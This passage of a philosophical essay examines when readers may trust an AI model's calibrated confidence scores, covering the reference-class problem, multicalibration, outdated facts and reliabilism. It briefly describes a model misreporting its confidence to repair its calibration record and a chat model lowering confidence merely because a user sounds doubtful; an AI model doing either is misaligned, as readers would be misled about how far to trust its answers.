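- The question lies outside the system's validated domain. The score could reveal this by falling on unfamiliar questions. It may not fall, however, since Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tracked a model's consistency more than its accuracy on subjects unlike those in its training.
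- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. A single score can't reveal this, because a model may be as confident in a mistake that it always makes as in a fact. A tally of many scores against the correct answers can.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. The reader learns this only by asking a second source. If one model then gives 80% to a birthday of 3 July and another gives 70% to 15 June, at least one of the figures is too high.
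- The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The score can't reflect these. Lange suggests asking the system for an updated assessment, but a chat model may lower its confidence just because the user sounds doubtful.

Lange's "total evidence" rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. He defines it as combining the system's output with the user's own reasons, but the user defers whenever none of the conditions applies. The rule also allows only two outcomes, deferring or not deferring. A calibrated score could allow for degrees in between, since a user who finds a mild reason for doubt could lower their confidence from 90% to 80% and still defer to some extent.

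### Which questions the percentage describes

Premise 2 claims that calibrated confidence gives the reliability of each answer, but calibration is a property of groups of answers. Suppose that 30 of the 60 answers to which B gives 90% concern familiar matters, and B gets them all right. The other 30 concern obscure matters, and B gets 24 of them right. The obscure ones can be divided again:

| Answers with 90% confidence | Number | Right | Accuracy |
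|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Familiar matters | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Obscure matters | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| Obscure birthdays | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Obscure acronyms | 10 | 5 | 50% |

B is calibrated over the sixty, but overconfident for anyone who asks only about obscure topics. This overconfidence can change whether a reader should accept an answer. If a wrong answer does six times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above about 86%. Counting the benefit of a right answer as 1, a reader who believes the 90% figure expects to gain 0.3 per answer, but will lose 0.4 on average because the true figure is 80%.

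Someone who wants to know what PGGB stands for might rely on the 90%, the 80% or the 50%. The narrowest group looks best, but the question also belongs to groups that the table leaves out, such as questions about film or about British organisations. B's accuracy may differ in each, and none of these groups contains all the others. If the reader keeps narrowing the group, it will eventually hold only this question, and B's accuracy in it will be either 0% or 100%.

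Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines it as frequency. Calling the 90% a degree of belief therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this point about medicine, in reply to Jonathan Fuller's proposal to interpret probabilities for individual patients as credences. Devanesan thinks the real difficulty is deciding which objective considerations to use. A doctor who describes 90% as her own degree of belief still has to choose between the survival rate for the patient's age and the rate for smokers.

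A defender of premise 2 can answer that human experts have the same problem. A patient who chooses a surgeon by her success rate doesn't know the rate for patients exactly like himself, but it is still reasonable for him to use the rate he has. This reply seems right. Requiring the one true probability for each answer would be unreasonable, but the reader can reasonably ask that the percentage also hold within groups of answers whose accuracy differs greatly.

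### Calibration within many groups at once

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2018, called multicalibration. A developer lists groups of questions, which may overlap, and requires calibration in every one of them:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{question in } g) \approx p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every listed group } g$$

The basic procedure is short:

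1. Look for a listed group and a confidence level at which confidence and accuracy differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Change the confidence of those answers to their actual accuracy.
3. Repeat until no such gap remains.

Applying this procedure to B raises its confidence in the 30 familiar answers to 100% and lowers its confidence in the 30 obscure ones to 80%, which reduces the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.144. Correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it, so the procedure may have to adjust the same answers several times. It still ends, because every correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. If each correction affects at least 1% of the answers and closes a gap of at least five percentage points, it lowers the score by at least 0.000025, so B would need at most 6,000 corrections.

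The reader doesn't need to know that their question counts as obscure, since the software assigns the question to its groups and the displayed percentage already reflects them. But the guarantee covers only the groups that the developer listed. Suppose a model gives 80% to a hundred answers, and the developer has checked calibration on acronyms and on film:

| | About film | Not about film |
|---|---|---|
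| Acronyms | 15 of 25 right | 25 of 25 right |
| Other questions | 25 of 25 right | 15 of 25 right |

The model correctly answers 40 of the 50 acronym questions and 40 of the 50 film questions, so it passes both checks. On acronyms from the film industry, such as PGGB, it is right only 60% of the time. The developer can add this combination to the list of checks, but twenty yes-or-no properties produce over a million combinations. Estimating an accuracy near 80% to within five points takes about 250 checked answers, and each combination would need its own set.

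A reader's private evidence also defines a group. The model's 78% is too high for the group of pharmacies that a reader has seen with their lights off on a Sunday, and no developer could have listed that group in advance. The total-evidence objection to premise 1 and the reference-class objection to premise 2 are therefore the same problem, because in both cases the reader knows something about the question that the percentage doesn't reflect.

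*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the reference class problem for somebody who makes many predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case. Large numbers help because they make it possible to test disagreements between models. If one model gives 200 answers 90% confidence and another gives the same answers 60%, at least one of them is miscalibrated on that group. Checking the answers shows which, and the developer can correct it. A hospital that uses a model for thousands of patients can benefit from this directly. A person with one question gets a better percentage, but it is still an average over questions that differ from their own.

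### When the questions or the facts change

A group's accuracy can also change after the test, sometimes only because the mix of questions shifts. If the share of obscure questions among those B answers with 90% confidence rises from half to five in six, its accuracy at that level falls from 90% to 83%, even though B has become no worse at either kind of question. Multicalibration handles this well, because confidences of 80% for the obscure questions and 100% for the others remain correct whatever the mix.

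Checking calibration group by group doesn't help if accuracy within a group later changes. In September 2026, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister. A test that June would have counted this answer as correct, and no division into groups could have corrected the confidence for a change of prime minister that hadn't happened yet. The same problem arises when a company replaces the model behind a product, because the earlier accuracy figures were measured on the old model.

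The defender can reply that these are reasons to keep testing. Lange makes ongoing reliability checks one of his minimum requirements for an artificial authority. Continued testing shortens how long a figure can be out of date, but a reader who asks the day after an election may still be the first to encounter the error.

### How little calibration demands

Even a perfect calibration record proves less than it seems to. The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster with coherent probabilities who learns each outcome before the next forecast must be practically certain of being calibrated in the long run. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded in 1985 that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster to another. Two such forecasters may disagree about tomorrow's rain, yet each is sure that their own probabilities will match the observed frequencies.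 Language models aren't coherent in this sense, since their confidences in different birthdays for the same person can add up to more than 100%. Still, the evidence that a model is calibrated can come only from checking its answers, not from its confidence in its own calibration.

Seidenfeld also objected that scoring forecasters on calibration over a limited number of forecasts tempts them to misreport. Suppose a model has given 80% to ten answers, and only six were right. It could repair its record by giving 80% to the next ten answers it is completely sure of. Sixteen of the twenty would then be right, which is exactly 80%, even though readers who relied on that figure would have trusted each of the first ten answers too much and each of the last ten too little.

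The remedy is to use a proper scoring rule as well. The twenty answers have a Brier score of 0.12 if the model reports its honest confidences of 60% and 100%, and a worse score of 0.16 if it reports 80% for every answer. A defender of premise 2 should therefore ask for both calibration and resolution. The imaginary model A lacks resolution because it gives every answer 70%.

### Whether the reader has the number

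Premise 3 often fails at present, because most answers come without a figure and readers disagree about what a percentage means.

This objection is less fundamental, because better presentation might answer it. A statement such as "Of 400 recent answers about drug doses with this confidence, 360 were right" would give the reader the percentage, the group it describes and the size of the test. Experiments would be needed to show whether readers would use this information well.

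### A record without reasons and reasons without a record

Even if all three premises hold as far as they can, the reader still doesn't know what the answer rests on. Reliabilists think this doesn't matter, because they hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to lead to the truth, even if the believer can't explain how. In "Reliability for degrees of belief" (2015), Jeff Dunn proposes measuring the reliability of degrees of belief by their calibration. Lange cites a similar view about medical AI from Durán and Jongsma, who argue that trust depends on reliable outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. Critics want reasons that the reader can check.

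Suppose an oracle answers questions about drug interactions, giving a percentage confidence with each answer but no explanation. Over ten thousand checked questions, its percentages have matched its accuracy for old and young patients and for common and rare drugs. A patient asks whether two drugs are safe together, and the oracle replies, "Yes, 97%."

The patient seems entitled to be 97% sure, provided they know about the oracle's record. A page of pharmacology would hardly help them, because they couldn't judge whether it was correct. A patient who found the oracle on an unmarked website and believed it just as firmly would be lucky, however reliable the oracle was. So the reader needs evidence of reliability, which can be a record and doesn't have to include the grounds for each answer.

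The critic has a stronger case when the patient knows something relevant. Jäger retells an anecdote about the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and gave no reason when asked. Bocheński did as he was told. If the instructor had added that he was 95% sure, Bocheński still would not have known whether the instructor had considered Bocheński's reasons for choosing 9,500 feet. A single sentence of explanation could have told him. The oracle's patient is in the same position if they have an unusual kidney condition and can't tell whether the 97% reflects it.

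The opposite case is a source that cites its evidence but states no confidence level. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 questions. A reader opens the cited pages, rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers, and mistakenly rejects 8 of the 80 right ones. Of the 77 answers they accept, 72 are right, which raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. Another reader doesn't understand the pages and rejects half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. The answers they accept are still only 80% right, but they may well feel more confident than before.

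A reliabilist can use this result, because reasons helped only the reader whose checking was itself reliable. The critic is therefore asking for a second reliable process. Unlike a track record, this process examines the current answer, so it can catch an outdated payment or a prime minister who has left office. The critic is also right that some readers want to understand the subject, which a percentage doesn't help them do. Popowicz reports Zagzebski's view that a person who can't have both should prefer more true beliefs to beliefs that reflect all of their own reasons. Somebody choosing a medicine might agree, but a pharmacy student, who needs to understand the subject, probably shouldn't.

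### The argument that survives

With these corrections, the argument becomes longer and more cautious:

1. If a source is substantially more reliable than the reader on a certain kind of question, the reader should start from its reliability on that kind, and adjust for any relevant evidence that the source lacked.
2. Checked answers show that the source's confidence matches its accuracy on that kind of question and in its important subgroups, and that it varies with the source's chance of being right. The tests are recent and large enough, and there is no sign that the model, the questions or the facts have changed since.
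3. The reader knows the confidence, what kind of question it describes, and that such tests exist.
4. So the reader may believe the answer to about that degree, until they find evidence against the answer or against the source.

Under this argument, a reader may trust an answer without opening the source, but is still free to open it and has good reason to when an error would be serious. The argument doesn't depend on the model having beliefs, understanding or responsibility, so it could apply to a chatbot as well as to a model that reads scans.

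In practice, the second premise excludes most uses. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet his conditions easily, but thinks that narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they undergo rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question anomalous results. A radiologist with such a system can rely on a score of 90% and adjust it for what she knows about the patient. A person who asks a general chatbot what PGGB stands for, and gets an answer with 60% confidence, has no record of how often that model's 60% answers about acronyms are correct, so the argument doesn't justify any particular degree of belief in the answer.
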